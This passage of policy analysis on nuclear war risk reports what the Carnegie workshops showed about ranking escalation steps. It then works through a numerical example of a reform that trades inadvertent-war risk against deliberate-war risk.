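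The Carnegie workshops give some support to ranking steps within one model. Although participants disagreed widely about the chance of all-out war, the three groups ranked the steps worth preventing in a similar order. The top three were the steps from an adversary's alert to its first nuclear use, from that use to American use, and from American use to an attack on a US state. Kwong and colleagues caution that this result partly follows from how they defined the benefit of preventing a step, since many participants expected escalation to pass through all three. The workshops give less support to comparing different crises, because the estimates varied too much to show whether a conflict with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China or Russia.

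Comparisons also fail when a policy lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose a reform halves the risk of inadvertent war but makes deliberate war 10 percent more likely. It lowers the total risk only if inadvertent war is more than a fifth as likely as deliberate war. If the annual risk of deliberate war is 0.01, the reform adds 0.001. The total still falls if the risk of inadvertent war is 0.02, the 2013 tree's mean, because the reform removes 0.01. But if that risk is 0.0002, the low end of the tree's range, the reform removes only 0.0001 and makes war more likely overall.
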